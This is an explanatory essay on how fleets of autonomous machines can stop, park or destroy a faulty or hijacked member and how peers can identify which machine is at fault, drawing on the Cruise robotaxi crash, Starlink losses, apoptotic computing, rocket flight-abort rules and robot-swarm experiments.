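On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked too late, hit her and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from investigations that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

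The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misread this one as a side impact, so it tried to pull over. The woman had been so close to the taxi that its bodywork largely hid her from the laser scanners. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise or track them. The dragging ended because a wheel slipped against her body and triggered a separate fault mode, which slowed the taxi to a halt. Otherwise the dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet.

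A plain stop response would have been much better for her, since the taxi had already stopped. Pulling over requires accurate information about the surroundings, and a collision is likely to make that information unreliable. A fleet would face this problem with any machine it had good reason to act against.

The crash doesn't prove that cars should always stay where they stop. Cruise estimated that, with this software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A car that stays in a live traffic lane risks a second crash and can block an ambulance. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars move so readily partly because earlier ones were criticized for blocking streets.

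Koopman suggests a short wait as the remedy. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. If it had waited for them, they could have kept it still. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the woman survived and also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. At a minimum, Koopman argues, a car should not move after a collision until its system has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath the car. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary.

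A self-policing fleet could do better here than a lone car. Another taxi a few metres behind might have had a clear view of the woman's legs. Machines that monitor a peer for misbehaviour could also signal to its backup whether the way is clear. If the backup received no signal, it could keep the machine where it was.

### The Starlink satellites

A spacecraft in orbit can't stop, and usually nobody can fetch it. Safe mode is its equivalent of pulling over. Typically, the spacecraft shuts down its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its radio on and waits for commands from the ground. Cutting all its power would leave it unable to receive them. Safe mode works well when little will happen to the spacecraft while it waits, which is usually true high above the atmosphere but less so near the atmosphere's edge.

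On 3 February 2022 SpaceX launched 49 Starlink internet satellites into an orbit as low as 210 kilometres. It chooses such low orbits so that air resistance quickly removes any satellite that fails its first checks. The next day a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance caused by material from the Sun, warmed the upper atmosphere and made it denser. SpaceX's *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022) reports that drag was up to 50% higher than in earlier launches. The company put the satellites into a safe mode, flying them edge-on like a sheet of paper to reduce drag. Its preliminary analysis indicated that the drag then kept them from leaving safe mode to climb, and that up to 40 would burn up.

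*Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022* (2022), a later account by government forecasters and SpaceX engineers, reports that the team managed to command only 11 of the 49 satellites into the edge-on position and that the other 38 were lost. If so, safe mode may have saved the satellites that reached it rather than trapping them, and the others may have been lost because they never reached it.

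The cause of the loss is also in dispute. In *NORAD tracking of the 2022 February Starlink satellites*, Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues (2025) found that the North American tracking network never listed 32 of the satellites. They argue that no published explanation accounts for such a quick loss, and mention collisions between satellites during release as a remote possibility. They also note that safe mode needed a command from the ground, which took time and required each satellite's antenna to point roughly the right way.

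Citing the loss simply as a failure of safe mode would therefore be a mistake. The accounts agree, however, that the satellites had very little height to spare while they waited. SpaceX responded by starting later satellites higher. Hapgood, Liu and Lugaz (2022), in *SpaceX-Sailing Close to the Space Weather?*, report that a launch later that month started from 300 kilometres and carried 46 satellites instead of 49.

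The launch nevertheless failed safe for people. SpaceX stated that the falling satellites posed no collision risk to other satellites and would burn up completely, which was part of the reason for starting so low. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show in Melbourne in July 2023 where, after a technical fault, as many as 440 of 500 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River. The operators lost almost 350 drones, but again nobody was hurt. The response was meant to be recoverable, but for the machines it was about as final as an explosive charge.

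### More than one way down

Defenders of the safe-state response can answer much of this by giving the machine several ranked fallback states. Smith suggested ranking stopping places for cars, from the traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. An air-collision system related to Auto GCAS considers nine escape manoeuvres. Such systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre is still available and then carry it out.

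Drone 7 might have a list like this:

| Fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|
| Return to the depot | position-finding, full control, a well-charged battery |
| Fly to the nearest prepared landing site | position-finding, full control, some battery |
| Land on the nearest empty ground | a downward camera, most of the rotors |
| Descend slowly where it is | balance and height sensors, most of the rotors |
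| Cut the motors and open a parachute | the parachute and its release |

Each step down the list requires less of the drone and leaves more to chance on the ground. The last entry is a stop response, so a designer can combine stopping with seeking a safe state, using the stop only when every better option has become impossible.

The list also accounts for damage better than a single backup would. Auto GCAS must not start a rescue if a system it depends on has failed, because with bad navigation data it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. That rule is sensible in an aircraft with a pilot, but a fleet acts only on machines that seem to have something wrong with them, so a backup that needs everything in working order would often be unavailable. A false satellite-positioning signal is worse, because the backup would still run but would fly to the wrong place. The peers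 can see drone 7 from outside and could send it its true position, but hostile peers could then steer it with false ones. Drone 7 would have to require matching positions from more peers than an attacker is likely to control.

Adding fallbacks gives the machine more decisions to make. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that, when a drone is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, deals with the more critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the boundary as a result. A planner that considers both dangers together can find a better way out, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. Each addition also gives engineers more to verify. Simplex is persuasive because the trusted part is small, but a backup that can choose between five landings, process camera images and evaluate its peers' reports may end up nearly as complicated as the controller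 it replaces.

The safety calculation has to account for how long the machine will wait in its safe state. A proof that a machine never leaves its safe set covers only the quantities in the model, and Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in one of their spacecraft examples. Once drone 7's model includes its battery, hovering no longer counts as a safe state, because the drone will fall after perhaps 20 minutes. It therefore has to land before the wait begins. A car stopped in a traffic lane has no such deadline, but its risk adds up for as long as it stands there, so its designers need to know how quickly help will come.

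None of these replies removes the delay before the machine comes to rest. If drone 7 takes 40 seconds to reach an empty field, it still has its speed, battery and cargo during that time, and the safety of the people below depends on the hijacker being unable to get into the override unit.

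## The case for destroying the machine

A drone that has stopped or landed still works. The hijacker may reach it before its owner does and fly it again, or copy the private key it uses to sign its reports. In SkyGrid's design, a hijacker with a stolen key could keep casting votes until the other drones stopped accepting that key. A halted program is even easier to revive, because restarting it takes seconds and nobody has to retrieve it. Destroying the machine removes these dangers, as does deleting the program, provided no other copy exists.

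Some machines also have no safe state. Most rockets can't hover or turn back in the first minutes of flight, and a rocket whose engines cut out falls with much of its propellant still on board. Breaking the tanks open in the air burns or scatters the propellant and leaves less of it to explode on the ground.

Speed is a weak argument for destroying a machine instead of just stopping it. If drone 7 needs 40 seconds to reach an empty field, either detonating an explosive charge or cutting the motors would save nearly all of that time. Destruction is better than a plain stop only if the halted machine remains dangerous, because of what it contains or who might restart it, or if the hijacker has disabled the ordinary means of stopping it.

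### Death by default

SkyGrid's destruct messages, like its other override votes, can't reach a machine whose captor is jamming its radio. In apoptotic computing, a program or robot instead destroys itself unless it keeps receiving a signal to stay alive. Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at Ulster University, began the project in 2002 and developed it with Mike Hinchey of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. RoboRebound later also used the absence of a signal as its trigger.

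The name comes from apoptosis, the controlled self-destruction of cells. Sterritt and Hinchey explain in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* that a cell receives an order to kill itself whenever it divides, and survives only if a second signal overrides the order. Division is the riskiest moment for the body because a cell that never stops dividing becomes a tumour. The body can kill a runaway cell by withholding the second signal, without having to find the cell or get a message to it.

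Computers already exchange signals about their condition, such as the "heartbeat" a server sends its cluster to show that it is still running. A stay-alive signal instead comes to the machine from outside and confirms that the machine is behaving acceptably and is still where it should be.

The second condition matters because a machine can do damage without being faulty. Sterritt and Hinchey borrow an example from Michael Greenberg and colleagues, in which a university gave a new computer the name of a server it had retired a few years earlier. The new computer began to receive emails, many of them three years old, that had been waiting on other machines for the old server to return. A mobile agent, a program that moves from computer to computer, could wait in the same way and then install an obsolete upgrade that brings down the network. Its credentials would be valid and its code intact,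 so RoboRebound's auditors would find nothing wrong with it. If its permission to exist had lapsed after a week, it would have deleted itself long before it could install the upgrade.

In *Apoptotic Robotics*, Sterritt distinguishes this "strong" form from a "weak" one, in which the machine runs until it receives a destruct signal. Sterritt argues that only the strong form can guarantee safety, because a destruct signal will never reach an agent carrying password updates inside a hostile network, and a robot that adapts its own behaviour might learn to ignore one.

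### When the signal is lost, forged or withheld

The two forms fail in opposite ways:

| What happens to the signal | Stay-alive signal | Destruct signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or jammed | a healthy machine destroys itself | a captured machine survives |
| Forged | a captured machine survives | a healthy machine destroys itself |
| Wrongly withheld by its issuer | a healthy machine destroys itself | a captured machine survives |

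A stay-alive signal therefore protects people from a machine that is out of reach, but it can also destroy healthy machines. How often this happens depends on how many missed signals a machine tolerates. Suppose 20 drones each expect a signal every second for eight hours a day, and one signal in 100 goes missing at random. If three misses in a row trigger destruction, the fleet loses a healthy drone about every two days. If it takes five, nearly 50 years pass between such losses, but a hijacked drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres instead of 45 before it destroys itself. Radio signals don't fail at random, however. A jammer can block every drone's signal for minutes, and then tolerating five misses instead of three makes very little difference.

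The signal has to be signed and dated, like RoboRebound's tokens, so that a hijacker can't forge one or replay an old one. In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems*, Sterritt and Hinchey propose a related check, the ALice ("Autonomic License") signal, with which a visiting agent and its host prove their credentials to each other. An unsatisfactory exchange may lead to self-destruction.

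Whoever issues the stay-alive signals can destroy any machine by not sending them. If there is only one issuer, the fleet again has the single master that SkyGrid's inventors wanted to avoid, and if that master breaks down, every machine could be destroyed. RoboRebound avoids this because its tokens, which are in effect stay-alive signals, can come from any sufficiently large group of neighbours.

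Sterritt and Hinchey also propose a milder response than destruction, based on quiescence, a state in which some cells stop dividing but may start again later. A quiescent agent sleeps while someone finds out what has happened, then either resumes work or destroys itself. Sterritt and Hinchey suggest that the agent with the obsolete upgrade could go to sleep just before installing it and wait for confirmation.

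This makes a lost signal much less harmful. A machine could go to sleep after a few seconds of silence and destroy itself only after several days, which would give its owner time to repair a broken transmitter. Sleep is easy for a program and safe for most warehouse robots. If Drone 7 were in the air, it would have to land before going to sleep, so the milder response would still need everything that a safe-state response needs.

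### A swarm among the asteroids

Sterritt and Hinchey developed these ideas around a NASA mission concept, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm, which they expected to fly between 2020 and 2030. It would send 1,000 very small spacecraft to the asteroid belt. Most would be workers with one instrument each. "Rulers" would choose which asteroids to study, and "messengers" would relay communications. The planners expected to lose 60% to 70% of the craft on arrival.

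If a worker's behaviour endangered the mission and it failed to repair itself, a ruler would withdraw the worker's stay-alive signal. Another worker would take over its task, or the swarm would request a replacement. A ruler would also withdraw the signal from workers damaged in a collision and from craft whose batteries no longer recharged properly after months of use. During a solar storm, the workers could become quiescent to protect themselves. Sterritt and Hinchey's *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* describes self-destruction as a last resort for problems that verification before launch failed to prevent and the craft can't correct. Asking Earth first could take more than 40 minutes round trip.

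The swarm is about as favourable a setting as a destroy response could have, and a delivery fleet shares none of its advantages. Nobody lives near the swarm, the mission can continue after losing most of its craft, and no mechanic will ever recover a craft left in a safe state. Sterritt and Hinchey also treat mission control as a "trusted private environment", which removes most of the danger of forged signals.

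The proposal has remained mostly a design. In 2004 its inventors conceded that they could only put it forward as a concept, because there were no agreed standards for software agents. *Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing* (Sterritt, 2020) reports that the work with NASA led to 16 patents, and describes research on a "killswitch" for CubeSats, satellites built from units the size of a large grapefruit. The killswitch is meant to avoid adding to space debris, so "death" has to mean something gentler than an explosion. Sterritt also remarks that one would rarely want a self-destruct mechanism for a whole system, as opposed to its components.

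### Killing faulty agents in a simulation

Olsen and Siegelmann (2007), in *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, tested a version of the idea in HADES, a simulation whose agents repair themselves if they can and otherwise die. This version fits Sterritt's weak form, since the agents live until something triggers their death.

The agents occupy a grid of 40 × 40 × 20, or 32,000 sites. Healthy agents keep the sites around them empty, so the grid has room for only 4,000. At each step an agent takes one action. A damaged agent tries to repair itself, and deletes itself if repair keeps failing. An undamaged agent may copy itself into free space, with a probability of 0.0025 per step, or move towards the centre of the group. Healthy agents also die at random, with a probability of 0.0024 per step, and the copies replace them.

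An agent becomes "irregular" when damage disables its repair function, then its self-deletion, then the control that limits copying, and finally the copying function itself. It then copies itself without restraint, passes on the damage and pushes healthy neighbours aside. This sequence is very unlikely, but the descendants of a single irregular agent can fill all 32,000 sites.

Two signals limit the spread of irregular agents. An agent deletes itself once the signals it receives reach a set threshold. A healthy agent sends "Please Die" to its immediate surroundings when another agent intrudes on its space. Any agent that deletes itself sends "I Died" to those nearby, which is twice as strong. Irregular agents are packed together, so one death affects many of them, whereas healthy agents are spaced out and receive fewer signals.

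After 1,000 steps, the populations were as follows:

| Signals needed for deletion | Healthy agents | Irregular agents | Irregular share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of either kind, counted together | 2,996 | 89 | 2.9% |
| 2 of the same kind | 2,588 | 105 | 3.9% |
| 3 of the same kind | 2,187 | 170 | 7.2% |
| 10 of the same kind | 18 | 720 | 97.6% |
| 2 of the same kind, starting at 1,000 irregular agents | 2,021 | 224 | 10.0% |
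| 2 of the same kind, starting at 10,000 irregular agents | 15 | 656 | 97.8% |

Without the "I Died" signal, the irregular agents reached about 30,000, and fewer than 1,000 healthy ones remained after only 80 steps. Olsen and Siegelmann conclude that the limit should be low and the signalling should start early. When the signalling started late, it cut the irregular population from 10,000 to 656, but by then hardly any healthy agents were left to rebuild the system.

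This is a good argument for quickly killing anything that copies itself, such as a computer worm, even on weak evidence. It applies poorly to drone 7, which can't reproduce. HADES also replaces dead agents at no cost, so it can tolerate wrongful kills that would bankrupt a delivery company. Its design makes such kills likely, because an irregular agent can push a healthy one into another agent's space, where the healthy one receives the "Please Die" signals. Olsen and Siegelmann report which agents survived but not how many healthy ones the signals killed. Even in the best run, the healthy population finished a quarter below its normal level, which they attribute to random deaths, slow copying and lack of space.

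The irregular agents also delete themselves when they receive enough "Please Die" signals, even though they ignore every other rule, and they never send false signals. If hijacked drones did send them, two could destroy any other drone in a fleet with a limit of two signals. When Olsen and Siegelmann apply the scheme to robots, the faulty robot powers itself off, and they assume that someone may come to repair it, so this is a stop response.

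### When a rocket has to be destroyed

Destruction is established practice in rocketry. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches in the United States, and its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) explains how an operator should decide when to end a flight. "Flight abort" covers anything from a pilot's choice of another landing site to an explosive charge, so the rules don't specifically require destruction. For a rocket that can't land, though, aborting means shutting off the thrust or blowing the vehicle apart.

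Whether a launch needs an abort system depends on its conditional expected casualties, the average number of people whom a given failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. In its simplest form the calculation is

*C* = Σ *pᵢ* × *A* × *ρᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the debris comes down in area *i*, *A* is the amount of ground on which it would hurt anyone standing there, and *ρᵢ* is the number of people per unit of ground in that area. If the debris endangers 1,000 square metres and is certain to fall where ten people live per square kilometre, *C* is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures. The word "conditional" is important. The figure assumes that the failure has occurred, so a rocket doesn't get a lower one by failing rarely.

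The operator calculates *C* for every reasonably foreseeable failure in each significant period of flight, as if the vehicle had no abort system, and counts only people outside the areas it controls. If the highest value exceeds 0.001, the operator must use flight abort unless it can satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. If the value is between 0.001 and 0.01, which is typical of remote launch sites and thinly populated flight paths, the abort system must meet the general standard for safety-critical equipment. If it is above 0.01, the system must meet a stricter "highly reliable" standard, and analysts may then assume it works 99.9% of the time.

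The operator then has to decide where to draw the lines. Engineers first simulate all the flights that could still achieve something useful. They then simulate malfunctions to find how fast a failing rocket can move its instantaneous impact point, the place where it would hit the ground if its thrust ended now. If that point can move 2 kilometres a second and the system takes three seconds to act, the limit must lie at least 6 kilometres short of the protected area, plus an allowance for the spread of debris. The calculation resembles the one used to determine when a Simplex backup must take over, although the response here is to destroy the rocket.

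Crossing a limit doesn't always justify destroying the rocket. Under the rules, an abort must never expose the public to more risk than letting the rocket fly on, and analysts compare the two risks for each malfunction. A rocket on the wrong heading may otherwise be working properly, as the FAA says of vehicles like the Ariane 5 that went off course in January 2018. It should be allowed to continue if its new path meets the ordinary risk criteria. Operators often switch off the abort system shortly before orbit, because an accidental explosion at that point would leave debris circling the Earth.

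The rules also handle lost tracking data more carefully than a simple stay-alive timer does. The rocket may have gone out of control, or a sensor may have failed on a rocket that is flying normally. The system starts a countdown whose length depends on where the rocket was and how it was moving when the data stopped. One accepted method ends the flight before the rocket could have reached a limit. If people were already within range of the debris, the system should wait until a normally flying rocket would have passed them. The rocket's permission to continue also expires at a place rather than a time, because it must pass a check on such things as tank pressure and acceleration before it reaches a continent.

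### From the safety officer to the onboard computer

In the older arrangement, a safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's track on displays and sends a radio command to end the flight. According to FAA guidance, the officer's reaction time is very uncertain and usually makes up the longest part of the delay, while the hardware typically takes less than a second. Officers tend to react more slowly if the rocket looked normal until just before it failed. Some train to send the command before the rocket crosses the limit.

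An autonomous system stores the limits in a computer on the rocket, which compares them with navigation data and triggers the abort itself. It needs no displays or radio link to the ground, and its delay is shorter and more predictable, so engineers can leave a smaller margin. It can't apply a rule such as "abort if the flight is obviously erratic", so engineers have to translate that into conditions the computer can check, such as how fast the rocket is rotating or whether its oscillations are growing. The FAA considers these programmed rules much more reliable than an officer's judgement for failures that engineers can foresee, but values the officer's discretion for those they can't.

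So the computer took over the last step of the decision. People still decide most of it months before launch, when they have time to argue about where the lines should go. The rocket's computer doesn't have to determine whether the rocket is malicious, and no other rocket votes on it.

### From the launch range to the town

Several conditions of a rocket launch make destruction easier to justify. The operator clears people from the area around the pad, and the flight path usually runs out over the sea. Dedicated instruments track a single vehicle whose course is planned in advance. Destroying a healthy rocket by mistake is expensive but usually harms nobody.

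Drone 7 is flying over a town with, say, 4,000 people per square kilometre. If one in five is outdoors, roofs fully protect the rest, and the falling drone endangers 5 square metres, *C* is about 0.004. Blowing the drone into ten pieces that each endanger 2 square metres raises *C* to 0.016, above the level at which the FAA would require a highly reliable system for a rocket. Even small pieces can be dangerous. The FAA's guidance uses an impact energy of about 15 joules as a threshold for danger to people on the ground, and a half-kilogram piece of drone reaches that after falling about 3 metres. Breaking up a rocket also disposes of tonnes of propellant, but this benefit doesn't apply to drone 7, which carries only a battery.

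The expected number of injuries also varies widely around the average, depending on where the drone comes down. In a playground of 2,000 square metres with 200 children, the intact drone would be expected to injure 0.5 of them, and the ten pieces would be expected to injure two if they all landed there. Over the river, both figures are close to zero. A rule borrowed from rocketry would let the peers destroy drone 7 over the river but not over the playground, unless it was carrying something more dangerous than its own debris. This rule would make the peers' votes much harder to use, because each vote would have to rely on a map of the people below, and the map would have to be correct when the charge went off.

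The clearest case for destroying a drone in the air is one that is carrying explosives toward a crowd and is still over water. For an ordinary delivery drone, destruction makes more sense after landing. The override unit could land drone 7, cut its motors and wait. If nobody with valid credentials reached the drone within an hour, the unit could erase the private key and short-circuit the controller, as SkyGrid's patent allows, without an explosive charge. The hijacker would be left with a drone that could not fly or vote. If the accusation was false, the owner would need a new circuit board.

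## Whether the fleet can tell which machine is at fault

Every response described so far depends on the fleet being right that drone 7 is faulty. If the fleet has picked the wrong drone, it stops, lands or destroys a healthy one while the faulty one keeps flying. If it can't decide which drone is faulty, it does nothing.

Detecting a fault is easier than identifying the faulty machine. If drone 4 reports that drone 7 is 30 metres away, and drone 7 reports that drone 4 is 80 metres away, at least one of them is wrong, but the reports alone don't show which. In Schneider's fail-stop design, both program processors could halt when they disagreed. A fleet that did the same would ground two drones for every fault, and a hijacked drone could ground any neighbour by contradicting it.

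### Machines that know only what they are told

Computer scientists first studied this problem for machines that learn about each other only through messages. In the Byzantine Generals Problem, the working machines must reach the same decision even if faulty ones send false messages. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Roughgarden, 2021) restates the classical result of Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. Without signatures, *n* machines, *f* of them faulty, can solve the problem only if *n* > 3*f*. A fleet of 20 could therefore tolerate at most six faulty machines.

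The smallest fleet that can't tell which machine is at fault has three machines, one of them Byzantine, meaning that it may send false messages. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the intuition with an example in which machine B reports to A that C is Byzantine, and to C that A is. A receives reports from B and C that each blame the other, and can't tell which one is faulty.

The proof starts from the assumption that three drones, A, B and C, have a procedure that always works. Each drone starts with an opinion about drone 7, either 0 ("conforms") or 1 ("does not conform"). To work, the procedure must bring the honest drones to the same verdict, and if they all start with the same opinion, that opinion must be the verdict. The next step is to connect two copies of each drone in a ring, in the order A₀, B₀, C₀, A₁, B₁, C₁ and back to A₀. The copies marked 0 start with opinion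 0 and those marked 1 start with opinion 1.

None of the six machines lies, but each receives messages only from its two neighbours. Any neighbouring pair therefore receives exactly the messages it might have received in a group of three whose third member lied. So A₀ and B₀ must settle on 0, and so must B₀ and C₀. Likewise, A₁ and B₁ must settle on 1. But C₀ and A₁ are also neighbours and must agree, yet C₀ has settled on 0 and A₁ on 1, so the procedure can't exist.

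The same limit applies to many other tasks a fleet might perform. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), Nancy Lynch recalls that she, Michael Fischer and Michael Merritt proved it for five problems, including clock synchronisation, with one style of proof.

Signatures help a great deal. If nobody can forge a signature and every message arrives reliably, the machines can agree on what one of them has announced, no matter how many others are faulty. According to Roughgarden, this takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages. B can no longer misquote C, and if B signs contradictory statements for A and C, they can prove the lie by comparing the two statements. SkyGrid's drones could benefit from this because they sign their reports.

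However, reliable delivery is hard to achieve over radio. On an asynchronous network, where a message may take any length of time to arrive, a drone that has heard nothing from a peer can't tell whether the peer has failed or its message is still on the way. Waiting longer makes a mistake less likely but never rules it out.

Unlimited delays also bring back the limit of 3*f* + 1, even with signatures. Suppose seven of the 20 drones may be liars. A drone collecting opinions can't wait for more than 13, counting its own, because the seven liars may never answer. But the seven missing opinions could belong to honest drones with slow connections, in which case liars supplied seven of the 13, a majority. With six possible liars, the drone can wait for 14 opinions, at least eight of them honest.

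### What sensors change

Drones can see one another, unlike the generals in the classical problem. If drone A can see C keeping to its corridor, a false report from B that C has left it will have little effect. Sensors also help when a drone stops transmitting. If a neighbour's camera shows it still flying its route, it hasn't crashed and has probably lost only its radio.

The override unit also removes some of the need for the drones to agree about drone 7, because it only has to count their signed votes. Suppose *f* of the *n* observers are liars and a conviction needs *t* votes. Then *t* must be greater than *f*, or the liars could convict a healthy drone by themselves, and no greater than *n* − *f*, or the honest observers couldn't convict a faulty drone without the liars' help. Both conditions can hold when *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. Nine observers with a threshold of five could therefore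 cope with four liars, whereas agreement without signatures would allow only two.

The stricter limits still apply wherever the drones need a common record, such as SkyGrid's ledger. If jamming splits the fleet, each part may continue with its own version of that record. The calculation for nine observers assumes that an honest observer is always right, even though its sensors can be wrong.

### Nine observers and drone 7

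Suppose nine drones can see drone 7 and five votes convict it. At each check, an observer flags a healthy drone by mistake with probability 0.05 and a faulty drone, correctly, with probability 0.9. If the observers make their mistakes independently, the probability of a conviction is

*P* = Σ C(9, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)⁹⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

where *p* is the chance that one observer flags the drone and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* observers out of nine. For a healthy drone, *p* is 0.05 and *P* comes to about 0.00003. For a faulty one, *p* is 0.9 and *P* is about 0.999. Observers who are each wrong about a healthy drone once in 20 checks thus wrongly convict it only once in about 30,000.

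The reliability of a conviction also depends on how rare faults are. Suppose 1 drone in 10,000 is faulty at any given check. In a million checks, the observers will examine about 100 faulty drones and convict nearly all of them. They will also convict about 33 of the 999,900 healthy drones they examine. About 100 of the 133 convicted drones, or 75%, will therefore be faulty.

The weak point is the assumption that the observers' errors are independent. An observer works out where drone 7 is by measuring its distance and direction, then adding its own position. If someone broadcasts a false satellite-positioning signal that shifts all nine observers' calculated positions 40 metres east, they will all report drone 7 as 40 metres east of where it really is, and outside its corridor. Their reports will match closely, so the ledger will accept them as confirmed.

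Suppose there is a 1% chance at each check that a common cause of this kind makes all nine flag drone 7. In a million checks, the observers now identify about 10,000 healthy drones as faulty, along with the same 100 faulty ones, so only about 1% of the drones they identify are actually faulty.

A stricter vote makes this worse. If the fleet required all nine votes, independent mistakes would almost never convict a healthy drone, but the false signal would cause as many wrongful convictions as before. All nine observers would agree on only 39% of the faulty drones, so the share of convicted drones that were faulty would fall to about 0.4%. Adding observers that use the same satellite signal wouldn't help. For even half of convictions to be correct, the common cause would have to occur in no more than about one check in 15,000. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure may be far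 lower over a quiet town, but a fleet designed to deal with hijackers should also be designed for faked signals.

### Robots that check on their neighbours

Experiments with robots show how well real observers detect faults, though most have used small, slow machines on laboratory floors or in simulation. The simplest design checks only whether a robot is still working. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009), each robot flashed its lights in time with its neighbours, as some fireflies do, and a robot that stopped flashing counted as failed. The swarm detected failed robots correctly and promptly, both in trials with real robots and in simulation.

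This design presumes that a robot is faulty if it stops flashing, which works best for complete breakdowns. Christensen's *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* extends it to lesser faults by having a robot stop flashing when it detects a fault in itself, though a hijacked robot would keep flashing. The self-check was a neural network trained on sensor data from real robots, recorded during normal running and after Christensen had introduced a fault.

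In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) had robots judge one another's behaviour instead. They simulated 20 robots in an arena 3 metres square. Each robot described its neighbours by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a neighbour was moving and whether it had others close by. A program modelled on the immune system then flagged only rare behaviour. Once a robot had received more than five votes, the swarm adopted the majority's verdict. Voting restarted every ten seconds.

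When one robot in the swarm was faulty, how often the swarm identified the fault depended heavily on its type. While the robots gathered, dispersed, flocked or homed in on a beacon, the swarm identified five of the seven fault types an average of 89% of the time, and the other two 55% and 32% of the time. Proximity sensors stuck at zero often went unnoticed because healthy neighbours moved out of the faulty robot's way. A fault in the sensors that locate other robots hardly showed when the task didn't require those sensors, and in a foraging task the swarm recognised it only 1% of the time.

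The swarm also flagged healthy robots 1% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a fleet of 20 would have an average of 0.4 healthy robots flagged at any moment. The 2% rate is hundreds of times higher than the 0.00003 calculated for drone 7, although both systems use a vote. One likely reason is that the robots did not judge independently. Before judging a neighbour, they exchanged descriptions of it and adopted the most common version, so one misleading description could affect many votes.

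Detection was also slow. In preliminary tests it took 51 seconds on average, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were out of step. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel more than 750 metres in 51 seconds. Tarapore and colleagues could reduce false accusations by observing for longer before deciding, but this always made detection slower.

In a doctoral thesis, Millard identifies a deeper weakness in an earlier version of this method. If "normal" means whatever most neighbours are doing, a robot surrounded by faulty neighbours will look like the faulty one. Millard proposes giving each robot a simulator and a copy of its neighbours' control program. The robot runs the simulation several times from the current positions and compares where each neighbour could plausibly end up with where it actually goes. Unlike RoboRebound's auditors, Millard's robot watches its neighbours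 from outside, so it could notice a faulty sensor. But the simulation has to reproduce what the neighbour senses, and that is much harder over a town than in an arena.

Later studies don't suggest that bigger swarms or newer methods have solved the problem. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) tested another model based on the immune system. One version mostly eliminated false accusations once the swarm had five robots, and adding more brought no consistent improvement. In one set of tests, a more elaborate version had a high rate of false accusations at every swarm size.

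*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) simulated faults that come and go, with radio noise corrupting the messages. With two faulty robots, the method stayed above about 75% accuracy and below about 10% false accusations only when the fault appeared at least a quarter of the time and noise corrupted no more than about one bit in ten at each relay. Occasional faults are therefore hard to catch, and a false-accusation rate near 10% would be unworkable for a fleet that checks its members every few seconds.

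### Robots that lie about the floor

Deceptive machines are harder to deal with than broken ones because they can control what the others observe. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo studied them with up to 24 real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). The robots wandered over black and white tiles and had to agree on what share was white. The right answer was 25%, but as many as nine robots always reported 0%.

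Each robot had to pay digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program on a shared blockchain compared the estimate with the swarm's current average and rewarded the robot only if the two were close enough. The liars earned nothing for their estimates, so they gradually ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. With nine liars, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A simple average would have been near 16% instead of 25%.

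Nine liars out of 24 robots is more than the seven that agreement without signatures would allow. The robots signed their messages, and the liars attacked only the estimate, not the blockchain. A robot without tokens lost its influence on the estimate but could still drive around.

Even here, two honest robots in one simulated ten-hour run earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots because they had submitted estimates after only a few readings. The program rejected these estimates as inaccurate, and the two robots never caught up. Losing tokens is a mild penalty, but a fleet that counted such early mistakes as votes for destruction would have destroyed two healthy machines.

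The false estimates in these trials were also easy to detect. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested ones that were harder to detect. The 2023 program rejected estimates more than 10 percentage points from the average, and any robot in the swarm could read that rule. The faulty robots therefore reported 9 points below the average, with a little random noise, and gradually pulled it down without being rejected. In another test, half the swarm sent false estimates from the start and drove the average towards zero. Correct estimates from robots that joined later were then far from the average, so the program rejected them.

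### False accusers

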